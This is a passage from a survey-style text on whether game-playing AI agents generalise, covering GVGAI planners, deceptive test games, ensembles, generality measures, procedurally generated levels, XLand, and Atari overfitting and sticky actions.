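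Results on small samples of games could also mislead. Sironi and colleagues designed versions of MCTS that adjust their own settings during play. At first, these seemed to help wherever ordinary MCTS did badly and to do no harm elsewhere. When Sironi and Winands tried more games, the adjustment made a difference in only a few, and one of the best-known tuning methods significantly improved results in just one.

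Perez-Liebana and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty comes from the developers. Developers decide what an agent should look for by thinking about games they know, in which some objects are dangerous, others are worth collecting and others produce more objects. A secret game may depend on something that no developer thought to make an agent look for.

### Games designed to mislead the agents

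In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) deliberately tested such assumptions. They ran 36 agents from the competition on 11 levels of seven games, one of them an existing GVGAI game. Each agent played each level ten times with the usual simulator. They defined a "rational" result for each level, usually a minimum score, and counted how often agents reached it.

In some of the games, greedily taking the most immediate points leads to a loss. In Sister Saviour, the player earns two points for each hostage killed and one for each hostage rescued. But a player who rescues all three can defeat a scorpion worth 14 points, while one who kills them cannot and will lose. Agents reached the rational result in only 14 of 360 plays.

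DeceptiZelda exploits the way planners sample possible futures. A short, safe route leads to an exit worth one point, and a corridor full of enemies leads to one worth ten. Most random walks down the corridor end in death, so a planner that concentrates on promising moves soon stops exploring it. On the first level, 4 of 360 plays succeeded.

WaferThinMints is a trap for agents that form general rules about objects. Each piece of food adds a point until the tenth, which kills the player. Most agents did well, probably because a planner with a simulator can predict that the tenth piece is fatal without any general rule about food. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the few agents that failed completely do rely on such rules. When they added an exit to the level, the number of agents that got the best result at least once fell from 26 to 8, because most left early.

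Leaving early may not be a mistake. In the competition, a win counts for more than any score, so an agent that walks straight out with two points has done what is rewarded. The same is true of several other levels, where both the tempting route and the better one end in a win. The greedy choice in Sister Saviour is a clearer mistake because it loses the game.

The rankings changed considerably. IceLab, which had never finished above tenth in the official competition, came first, while MaastCTS2 came 15th. But some champions did well, with Return42 second and YOLOBOT fourth. A different ranking method, which counted the levels on which an agent succeeded at least once, may also explain part of the change.

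An agent's failure on these games shows that it has a weakness, but is little evidence of how it would do on an ordinary new game, because the designers knew how the agents worked and chose games to defeat them. Anderson and colleagues believe that one could design a set of games to put any particular agent last. Anderson (2020), in *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems*, adds that designers often find it trivial to invent problems that agents cannot solve but people usually can. The comparison with people matters more. Every planner has some weakness, but an agent with human-like generality would not fail so often on games that people find manageable.

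### Ensembles: more games, fewer wins

If different methods fail on different games, combining several might cover more games. YOLOBOT picks one method at a time, whereas Anderson and colleagues built ensembles in which several methods, called voices, recommend a move at the same time. Their most successful ensemble had two voices, both using OLETS. One searched for moves that would win or raise the score, and the other for moves that would reach new parts of the level. Each voice had half of the 40 milliseconds, and the ensemble made whichever move had the highest estimated value.

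The team ran 12 agents on 28 games, up to 150 times per game:

| Agent | Plays won | Games won at least once |
|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 55.7% | 25 |
| OLETS ensemble | 53.6% | 27 |
| MCTS | 40.0% | 19 |
| MCTS ensemble | 33.3% | 22 |
| One-move lookahead | 21.5% | 12 |
| Random moves | 9.3% | 15 |

Both ensembles won at least once in more games but won fewer plays overall. The OLETS ensemble's overall win rate fell by only two percentage points, but its results in individual games changed much more. It won 59 of 150 plays of Sister Saviour, where OLETS had won one. Its win rate fell from 96% to 30% in Plaqueattack and from 99% to 76% in Chopper. The team thinks that the exploring voice sometimes gave its moves such high values that the agent ignored the aim of the game.

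Counting games won at least once is a generous measure of breadth, because one lucky win in 150 attempts is enough for a game to count. By this measure, random play looks broader than the one-move lookahead that won most of the camel races. An ensemble's extra two or three games may therefore be luck, although the gains in Sister Saviour are far too large to be explained that way.

In the thesis, Anderson also reports that ensembles took the top three places by win rate on the deceptive games. This result is encouraging, but the test was not fully independent because Anderson helped design both the games and the ensembles.

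### Which agents suited which games

GVGAI agents tend to win some games consistently and lose others consistently, rather than winning at a similar rate in every game. Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2026), in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, used records of almost four million plays of 108 GVGAI games by 27 agents. The win rates of individual agents on individual games clustered near 0% and 100%. In each of 82 games, one agent had a better record than all the others. The team was looking for an efficient way to choose the best agent for each game, which would hardly be necessary if one agent were best at most of them.

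Researchers had seen the same pattern in the results of the 2015 competition, and some tried to predict which agent would suit which game. Bontrager and colleagues grouped the games by the types of object in them, but according to the survey, the groups seemed to differ mainly in difficulty. Mendes and colleagues trained a program to choose one of seven agents for each game based on the game's features. This combination won more often than any of the seven alone, so the agents' strengths were at least partly complementary and predictable.

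### Do good agents do well at everything?

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, examined the 2015 results using an idea from the study of human intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Charles Spearman, who discovered it over a century ago, attributed it to a single underlying "general factor", or g.

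The data covered 23 agents and 49 games. Each game had five levels, and each agent played every level five times, which gives 245 tasks (one per level) and 28,175 plays. Hernández-Orallo calculated the correlation between the agents' results on every pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on one task perfectly predicted scores on the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

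The average correlation over all 29,890 pairs of games was 0.106, and 17,464 of the correlations (58%) were positive. In one of Spearman's studies, the average was 0.47 among people of normal ability and 0.78 among those of low ability. An agent's skill at one GVGAI game was therefore a very weak predictor of its skill at another. The pattern was no clearer among the better agents. Hernández-Orallo concluded that the best agents were not really general-purpose players.

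The exact number is hard to interpret because two features of the data push the average correlation in opposite directions. On some tasks, every agent failed completely, and a correlation cannot be calculated when all the results are the same, so Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the results. The differences between agents on those tasks are therefore pure noise, which pulls the average towards zero. The 23 agents also included several basic sample programs, one of which moved at random, and agents that do badly almost everywhere tend to push correlations up.

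The list also leaves out YOLOBOT, Return42 and YBCriber, the three winners of the 2015 contests, so the conclusion about "the best agents" applies to the best of these 23. It fits what other studies found about the champions, but this study did not test them.

### Measuring generality separately from ability

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied their difficulty-based view of generality to the same 2015 results. They estimated each task's difficulty from how the agents performed on it and sorted the tasks into bands of similar difficulty. Their definition is:

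generality = 1 ÷ (sum of the variances of the agent's results within each band)

Variance measures how spread out the results are. Suppose there are four easy games and four hard ones. Agent X wins all the easy games and none of the hard ones. Its results do not vary within either band, so the variances sum to 0 and its generality is infinite. Agent Y wins two easy games and two hard ones. Its variance is 0.25 in each band, so the variances sum to 0.5 and its generality is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Both agents win half their games, but Y's failures on easy games suggest that it is a specialist.

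An agent that loses every game also has infinite generality by this definition, so the number is useful only alongside a measure of ability. To compare real agents, the researchers approximated generality by how steeply each agent's results fell as the games became harder.

They found almost no correlation between ability and generality (−0.03). This reassured them because it suggests that agents had not improved by becoming more specialised. It also means that the better agents were not noticeably more general. AIJim, a variant of MCTS, was among the more general agents, while NovTea, which like YBCriber looks for new situations, was less general.

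If game difficulty is ignored, abler agents look much less consistent (ability and evenness of results have a correlation of −0.84), largely because weak agents lose nearly every game. When each game is either won or lost, the variance of an agent's results is p(1 − p), where p is the share of games it wins. This variance is 0.09 for an agent that wins 10% of its games and 0.25 for one that wins 50%.

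The difficulty estimates also depend on which agents took part. If a new group of agents found the puzzles easy, the puzzles would move to an easier band, and an older agent's measured generality could change even though its play had not. In six of the 154 tasks that the researchers could analyse this way, weaker agents were more likely to succeed than stronger ones. Such a task might be badly designed, or it might be the only one of its kind, in which case the suite should include more like it.

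### What a general factor would prove

If the correlations in the 2015 data had been high, one number per agent would have summarised most of the differences between agents. An organiser could then have tested a new agent on ten games and predicted its results on the other 39 fairly well.

A strong factor would not have shown that any of the agents played well. If one agent won 2% of its plays in every game, another 4% and another 6%, the correlations would be perfect even though all three agents played terribly. A weak factor doesn't rule out generality either. If every agent won about 95% of its plays in every game, the small remaining differences would be mostly luck, and the correlations would be close to zero.

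A strong factor also wouldn't explain why some agents did better on all the games. They might have been better at working out what a game is about, or they might just have run faster and fitted more simulations into 40 milliseconds. If speed was the reason, the factor would predict results on other games with the same simulator and time limit, but it might disappear if either changed.

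## Learning agents on new levels: the GVGAI learning track and generated levels

In 2017 the GVGAI organisers added a track in which agents could not use the simulator. An agent had to learn a game by playing it repeatedly, and the organisers then scored it on new levels of the same game.

Under the first year's rules, as described in a survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues, an agent had five minutes to practise on the first three levels of a game and then played levels 4 and 5 ten times each. A very simple learning program won. YOLOBOT also entered, using its developers' own model of collisions in place of the simulator. The developers blamed that model for its poor results. Dockhorn and Apeldoorn later built an agent that learned an approximate simulator from its own play. It beat the best 2017 entry, but planners with the real simulator still did far better.

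Five minutes is very little time for this kind of learning, so in 2018 the organisers let teams train for as long as they liked on their own computers. They published two levels of each of three games and kept three more levels of each secret. The agents were therefore tested on new levels of games the teams already knew.

### One good score in 2018

Only one group entered in 2018, with two agents. For comparison, the organisers ran random play and three sample agents with neural networks, which came from Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*. They also ran the planner OLETS, which kept its simulator. These are some of the scores on the secret levels of game 1:

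| Agent | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (sample agent) | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| A2C (sample agent) | 8.1 | −1 | −2 |
| Winning entry | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random play | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS, with simulator | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

On level 3, DQN beat even the planner, which had a perfect simulator, but on levels 4 and 5 it did about as well as random play. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that level 3 closely resembled level 2, on which DQN had trained. If level 3 had been the only secret level, DQN would have looked like the better player.

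The learning agents had no such success on the other two games. Every learning agent scored 0 on all three secret levels of game 2. The sample agents could not play game 3, because its levels had different screen sizes.

### How DQN can memorise a map

DQN (deep Q-network), the method behind DeepMind's first Atari results, learns a number called a Q-value for each move on each screen. The Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow the move, with later rewards counting for less. A neural network takes the picture of the screen and outputs one Q-value for every available move. Training repeats four steps, given here with the settings that Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, used for GVGAI games:

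1. The agent makes a move. At first it moves at random, but by the end of training it picks the move with the highest Q-value about 90% of the time.
2. It stores the screen, the move, the reward and the next screen in a memory that holds 40,000 such records.
3. It draws 32 records at random and calculates a target for each: target = reward + 0.99 × highest Q-value on the next screen. If the game has ended, the target is just the reward.
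4. It adjusts the network so that its Q-values come closer to the targets.

If picking up a passenger in Ferry earns one point and nothing else scores, the Q-value of the pickup move approaches 1. The Q-value of the best move one step earlier approaches 0.99, and ten steps earlier, about 0.90. The reward spreads backwards until the agent can follow rising Q-values from its starting point to the passenger.

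This calculation only requires the network to give the right numbers for the screens in memory, which it can do without recognising a passenger. If those screens all come from two maps, "press up when the boat is in the third row, fifth column" fits them as well as "steer towards the nearest passenger". The first rule still works on a map that is nearly the same. On a very different map, the network still outputs a number for every move, and the agent makes the move with the highest number, even though training never corrected those numbers.

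Hu and colleagues found that a small change to a level could make such an agent fail. In their game GoldDigger, a DQN agent averaged 129 points on a training level. When they added a wall to that level, the agent got trapped in a corner and averaged −1. When they let it sometimes choose a move with a lower Q-value, it escaped and averaged 106. The agent had evidently learned something useful about the game, but it got stuck when it always chose the move with the highest Q-value.

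### Random play wins a contest

The learning track's later results were no better. At one of two contests in 2019, an agent that played at random came first with 9 wins in 180 plays, although the runner-up won 20. This was possible because agents earned points for their rank on each level, which depended mainly on score. At the other contest, the random agent came second with one win.

The organisers suspected that the secret levels differed too much from the training levels. For 2020, they made each secret level by changing one tile of a training level, changing several tiles, or joining the top half of one training level to the bottom half of the other. An agent based on Hu and colleagues' own method won, with 10 wins in 180 plays. Random play came second with 4 wins, ahead of the other four entries. The competition received no entries in 2021.

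In the 2020 maze game WaterPuzzle, the player fetches a key and takes it to a door. Hu's team reports that people find it extremely easy. Some of the team's learning agents could win on the training mazes, but none scored a point on the maze that differed from a training maze by one tile. The team thinks the agents had probably learned the winning path through a particular map.

### Choosing the training levels

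In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) tested whether better training levels could make up for having so few. They used A2C (advantage actor-critic), whose network outputs the probability of making each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. When a move turns out better than the estimate, training makes that move more likely.

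They trained agents on one or two levels of four GVGAI games for 50 million frames, then tested them on all five levels. The table shows some win rates for the plain version of A2C:

| Game | Training levels | Wins on those levels | Wins on the other three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 1 and 2 | 97%, 97% | 22%, 0%, 3% |
| Missile Command | 1 and 2 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 2%, 100% |
| Zelda | 1 and 5 | 72%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
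| Seaquest | 1 and 2 | 88%, 82% | 70%, 15%, 10% |
| Seaquest | 1 and 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The agent's 100% win rate on one new level of Missile Command doesn't measure its skill, because that level has more cities to defend than missiles to destroy them, so the player cannot lose. The agent's average win rate over all five levels is 60%, but almost all of its wins come from that level and the two training levels.

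Seaquest is the exception. The player rescues divers, and level 4 produces them five times as often as other levels. An agent trained there had many more chances to learn the value of divers, and it collected them on every level. It averaged 5,333 points on level 5, against 411 for the agent trained on levels 1 and 2. The researchers excluded one of the three training runs because it failed to learn, so the perfect record comes from two runs. Even so, replacing one training level made a far bigger difference than most teams' new algorithms had.

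More varied levels could also make training fail. The second level of Zelda has three kinds of enemy that move differently. Agents trained on levels 1 and 2 together almost never won on any level, including the two they trained on.

### Forty-seven levels of Sonic

OpenAI's *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) tried the remedy of more levels on commercial games. It used 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games and set aside 11 for testing. The test levels were mostly new layouts of objects and scenery from the training levels. An agent could practise on each test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours of play, and its final score was its average score over that time. The benchmark therefore measured both how well agents first played new levels and how quickly they learned them.

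Reaching the end of a level is worth 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed. The team tried Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, and PPO, a relative of A2C:

| Player | Average on test levels |
|---|---|
| PPO, no earlier training | 1,489 |
| PPO, trained on the other 47 levels | 3,128 |
| Rainbow, no earlier training | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, trained on the other 47 levels | 2,969 |
| People, one hour per level | 7,438 |

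Training on the 47 levels doubled PPO's score but hardly helped Rainbow. PPO also overfitted. After about 50 million training steps, it kept improving on the training levels but not on the test levels. It finished at 5,084 on the training levels and reached 3,926 on the test levels, even after practicing on them.

OpenAI then ran a public contest. While they worked, entrants could see their scores on five levels and a video of their agent playing one of them. That made developer-side overfitting easy, so the organisers ranked the finalists on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the order changed only slightly. The winning team used an improved version of PPO with earlier training and scored 4,692. The second-placed team used a version of Rainbow with no earlier training and scored 4,446. The third added levels from Sonic games for other consoles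 to its training and scored 4,430. The teams differed in other ways, but dozens of extra levels clearly did not give any of them a large advantage.

### How many generated levels are enough

Thousands of Sonic levels would have been hard to find, so OpenAI researchers wrote CoinRun, a simpler game with a level generator. The player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a practically endless supply. They gave every agent the same amount of play, then tested it on new levels from the same generator without letting it practice on them. They repeated the experiment with a game of random mazes.

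| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | CoinRun gap | Maze gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 points | – |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 points | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 points | 24.0 points |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 points | 15.2 points |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 points | 11.7 points |
| 64,000 | – | – | – | 0.9 points |

CoinRun provides the clearest evidence that training on more levels helps an agent play new ones. An agent trained on 100 levels did almost perfectly on them but failed on a third of new levels, while one trained on 16,000 did almost as well on new levels as on its training levels. The mazes needed roughly ten times as many levels as CoinRun before this gap became small, so the number of levels needed depends on the game.

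The table shows the better of two neural networks. The other, an older and smaller design, also had a gap of under two points after training on 16,000 levels, but the gap was small partly because its training score had fallen to 89%. It solved 88% of new levels, ten points fewer than the better network.

The researchers also tried to improve how well agents trained on 500 levels played new ones. Standard techniques against overfitting helped, such as penalising large weights in the network or covering parts of the picture with coloured blocks. Making the agent take random moves during training helped more than any of them. Randomness can make memorisation less useful to an agent in training, even though it may be a poor way to detect memorisation.

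*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels and had to complete each one to reach the next, roughly as in an Atari game. They seemed to become competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

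### A contest with four secret games

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that used the Procgen games and four new ones that entrants never saw. Teams submitted training code, not trained agents. The organisers ran the code separately on each of the 20 games, for at most 8 million steps and two hours, and then tested each resulting agent on 1,000 random levels. One track allowed training on any number of levels per game, and the other allowed only 200.

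The winning team scored 0.77 in the first track and 0.61 in the second, where 1 is roughly the maximum. All ten finalists and the organisers' baseline did worse with 200 levels, with the baseline falling from 0.37 to 0.20. Teams could enter different programs in the two tracks, so the drop only roughly measures how much a shortage of levels lowers scores.

The secret games made it harder for developers to tune their code to particular games, which mattered because almost every team relied on careful tuning. But they tested how general the methods were rather than how general the agents were, since no agent used anything it had learned in one game to play another.

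### Levels from another designer

CoinRun and Procgen used the same generator for their training and test levels. So did the Obstacle Tower Challenge, in which agents trained on 100 towers and were tested on five others. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* calls this "weak generalization".

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, tried a harder test. They wrote level generators for four GVGAI games, trained A2C agents on a new level in every play, and then tested them on the five levels that people had designed for each game. The table gives average scores in Zelda after 60 million steps of training:

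| Training levels | New generated levels | Fifth hand-made level |
|---|---|---|
| First hand-made level only | 0.51 | −0.58 |
| First four hand-made levels | 2.37 | 1.91 |
| Generated, always hard | 3.56 | −0.62 |
| Generated, easy at first | 4.28 | 0.96 |
| None (random play) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Highest possible score | 6.87 | 8.00 |

Agents trained on endless generated levels did best on new generated levels, but agents trained on four hand-made levels did better on the fifth hand-made level. The second result comes from only one level, but the results in Frogs, a version of Frogger, are starker. An agent that started on easy levels and moved to harder ones won 57% of its plays on hard generated levels and none on any of the hand-made ones.

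The agents had overfitted to the generator, but in Solarfox they did about as well on hand-made levels as on generated ones. A generator can produce up to about 10²⁴ levels in these games and still leave out something that a human designer would include. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure of variety unless the test levels come from the same source.

### XLand: varying the games as well

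All these agents trained on one game at a time, except in the Sonic work, which used three very similar games. DeepMind's XLand project varied the games as well as the levels. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world where up to three players move around, pick up objects and use simple gadgets. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there on about 700,000 games, each playable on many maps.

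A game in XLand consists of a goal for each player, built from a few relations such as being near, seeing, holding or being on something. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. The agent is given its own goal at the start, so it does not have to work out what the goal is.

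The researchers kept some games out of training, including Capture the Flag, in which each player tries to bring two cubes to their own base. The trained agent played it reasonably well without further training. It also earned some reward on every test level that a person could solve. This standard is easy to meet, since the goal has to hold for only one of 900 time steps, but the levels cover a wide range of games. Some of the agent's habits were useful in many of these games. For example, when it did not know how to reach a goal, it tended to try things until it recognised that it had met the goal.

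These were held-out games from a familiar task family. They had the same controls, physics and kinds of object, and their goals were built from the same relations. Capture the Flag combined these familiar elements in a new way.

Learning from a varied but fixed mix of games did not succeed, so the training process kept choosing new tasks to suit the agent's current ability. Zelda agents had a similar problem on a much smaller scale, when a second level with harder enemies stopped them from learning the first.

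### Rules that the agent has to discover

The second version of XLand hid some of the rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. The agent might know the whole rule, only part of it, or only that a rule exists.

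This is close to the pirate version of Ferry. The team's agent, AdA, plays a task several times in a row. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds and starts from the same position, but the agent remembers the earlier ones. Its network does not change during the test. Training on many such tasks has taught it to find the hidden rules in early attempts and exploit them in later ones.

Within minutes, AdA solved new tasks written by people, about as quickly as human players who had practised in XLand. How well it adapted depended on the size and complexity of the pool of training tasks, its memory, and how tasks were chosen during training. It could not adapt in XLand at all when its memory was an ordinary recurrent network.

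AdA is much stronger evidence than CoinRun that an agent can learn an unfamiliar game. But in all of its hidden rules, certain objects meet and others replace them. An agent can therefore learn in training to bring objects together and see what happens. That strategy would be useless in a game where the hidden rule involved a password or the timing of a jump.

### New levels or new games

Varied training can prepare agents for new games as well as new levels, depending on what it varies. Training on thousands of CoinRun levels prepared agents for more CoinRun levels, but there is no evidence that it would help with different rules. An agent trained on hundreds of thousands of XLand games could play new XLand games. The evidence covers only new games built from the same parts as those in training.

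The search procedures that Li and colleagues evolved on fifty games fit this pattern. They transferred to new board and card games but still relied on a simulator.

Games outside the training range remained very hard for agents in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* tested entries on three private games that summer, and the winner scored 12.58%, nearly twice the runner-up's score. In September 2026, a frontier model reached human-level efficiency on withheld games from the full benchmark. Neither result shows how much variety in training contributed, because neither test compared the same system after narrow and broad training, as the CoinRun experiments did.

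## Atari: one method, many separately trained agents

The Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, became the most widely used test of programs that learn by trial and error. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play the console's games through a single interface. The program receives the screen image and the score, and responds with one of 18 joystick actions. The team chose Atari partly because it had over 500 games, including shooters, puzzles and sports. Commercial designers had also made the games for people, so researchers could not have designed them to suit a favourite method.

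### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

Bellemare's team knew methods could overfit to a suite and proposed a protocol to prevent it. Developers would tune their method on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then run it on 50 others, ideally once and with no changes afterwards. The team drew the 50 at random from 123 eligible titles. On each test game, a new agent trained for 5,000 plays and was then scored on another 500.

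The test games were therefore new to the developers, but each agent had trained on the game it was tested on. This makes the protocol a good test of whether the method is general, but not of whether any single agent is.

The protocol immediately revealed a weak method. The team compared five ways of describing a game to the same learning algorithm. One of them, DISCO, detected objects on the screen and recorded their positions and speeds. It did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the test games. In Asterix, a tuning game, it scored 755 against 987 for the best alternative. In Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70 against 3,365 for the best alternative.

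Later researchers often abandoned the split between tuning and test games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that some teams chose their settings using the whole suite, and others tuned them separately for each game. Teams also disagreed about when a game ended and how to measure training. Some reported the score of the best version seen during training, which is partly luck, rather than that of the final version. Since the standard suite had only about 60 games, all public, the paper warned that methods could overfit to it and recommended restoring the split.

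### DQN and Agent57

DQN, a DeepMind method that learns to estimate the future reward of each move, made Atari famous as an AI benchmark in 2015. It played at human level or better in 29 of 49 games, according to Plaat.

Each game had its own trained network. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between using one network design for many tasks and using one network with the same learned weights. It puts DQN in the first group and says that DQN's settings were also the same for every game. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) says that the settings differed, but agrees that each game needed separate training. The 29 successes therefore support a general method but don't show whether the network trained on Breakout could play Pong.

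In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first such method to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual suite. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, measured performance as

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

If random play earns 100 points and a person earns 1,100, an agent with 600 points scores 50%. The table compares Agent57 with MuZero, an earlier DeepMind method that learns a model of the game and plans with it:

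| Measure | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Average score | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Average, counting at most 100% per game | 100% | 90% |
| Score at the 5th percentile of games | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the higher average because of very high scores in some games, such as Beam Rider (27,469%). In Venture, it did no better than random play.

Agent57 did better on the hardest games by adapting to each one. It learns 32 strategies at once, which differ in how much weight they give to unfamiliar situations and how heavily they discount later rewards. A controller tries them and more often uses those that score well.

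Skiing shows why this helps. The game penalises a missed gate only at the end of the run, so the agent has to give weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004% of its value, compared with 90% at 0.9999. An older method, R2D2, beat the human baseline in Skiing with the factor set to 0.9999, but that setting made it unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 is more general in this respect because it can choose a suitable value for each game, which a developer would otherwise have to do by hand.

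Agent57 also learned extremely slowly. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed. Later methods learned much faster. In Alien, Agent57 scored 3,094 points after a billion frames, while a successor, MEME, scored 41,049 after 200 million, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022).

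The result is weaker evidence about games outside the suite. Badia's team compared its design changes on ten of the 57 games, including Skiing, and reported each game's highest average score during training. No games were left to test the design on titles its developers had not studied.

### Memorised key presses

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original software, each game always started in the same state, and the same key presses nearly always led to the same result. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a good sequence of presses without looking at the screen.

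To show how serious the problem was, Machado and colleagues described a program called the Brute, which records every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. It repeats the best sequence so far, occasionally making a random move in search of a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, called sticky actions, adds a 25% chance at every time step that the previous action is repeated in place of the agent's new choice. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of direction would go exactly as planned only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). An agent that responds to what is on the screen can correct for the delay.

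| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed while DQN's hardly changed, so DQN was not simply replaying key presses. Starting each game from a random position, a common alternative, would have distinguished the two less clearly, because the game is still predictable after that.

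However, sticky actions don't change the game's rules, graphics or opponent behaviour, so an agent can still depend on a detail that happens to be the same in every playthrough.

### Changing the game after training

Some Atari cartridges had several versions of a game, which players selected with switches on the console. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested trained agents on these slightly different versions. They trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on nine other versions without further training. They also trained agents from scratch on each version, which helps separate overfitting from the extra difficulty of some versions.

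| Altered version | Default agent on default version | Default agent on altered version | New agent trained on altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 73 | 43 | 68 |

Space Invaders is the clearest case. The agent trained on the default version lost nearly two thirds of its score when the shields moved, even though a new agent learned the moving-shield version at least as well as the default. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the score fell more sharply, from 31.4 to 0.2, but that drop is harder to interpret because new agents also did badly in the heavier traffic.

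Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed difficulty more directly by making games easier. They edited the console's memory while a game was running to create versions such as Freeway with stationary cars and Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts.

About 130 people each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. Their scores rose from the original to the altered version in 13 of the games, but fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

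The agents trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Results from Pong suggest that agents failed because they relied on shortcuts. The computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the paddle. When the researchers kept that paddle still while the ball approached the agent, agents that relied on this shortcut missed.

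Results on the 15 games overstate how often agents fail, because the team chose changes that it already knew most agents handled badly. On a broader set of about 30 changes to 17 games, every method's performance still dropped significantly, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players. Programs that first convert the screen into a list of objects were mostly unaffected by colour changes, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance.

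In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games in new code and found the same general pattern. They trained agents with PPO on 15 games and tested them on a wider range of changes. Performance usually fell and rarely improved.

### Is the learner entitled to retrain?

If the claim is that the method is general, a defender can rightly reply that DQN is a way of learning, so it should be allowed to learn the altered game. New agents learned several of the altered versions about as well as the original games.

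If an agent had learned something general about Space Invaders, though, its earlier training should also help it learn a new version. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by training the default agents for another 50 million frames on each altered version. On seven of the nine versions, these agents scored higher than new agents trained on that version for the same number of frames. In Space Invaders with moving shields, they scored 926 and the new agents scored 754.

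Some of the benefit of earlier training may have come from simple habits. In Freeway's heavier traffic, points are so rare that a new agent seldom finds any, while an agent that already tends to press "up" finds them sooner. On a version of the cave game H.E.R.O. that starts at level 5, agents with earlier training did worse, scoring 497 against 1,425 for new agents.

The researchers then repeated the original training while penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network, two standard ways to reduce overfitting. Retrained agents reached 4,105 on that version of H.E.R.O., although results varied greatly between runs, and they beat new agents on eight of the nine versions. Without retraining, the techniques helped only a little. An agent that fails on a changed game can therefore still have learned something that helps it learn that game faster.

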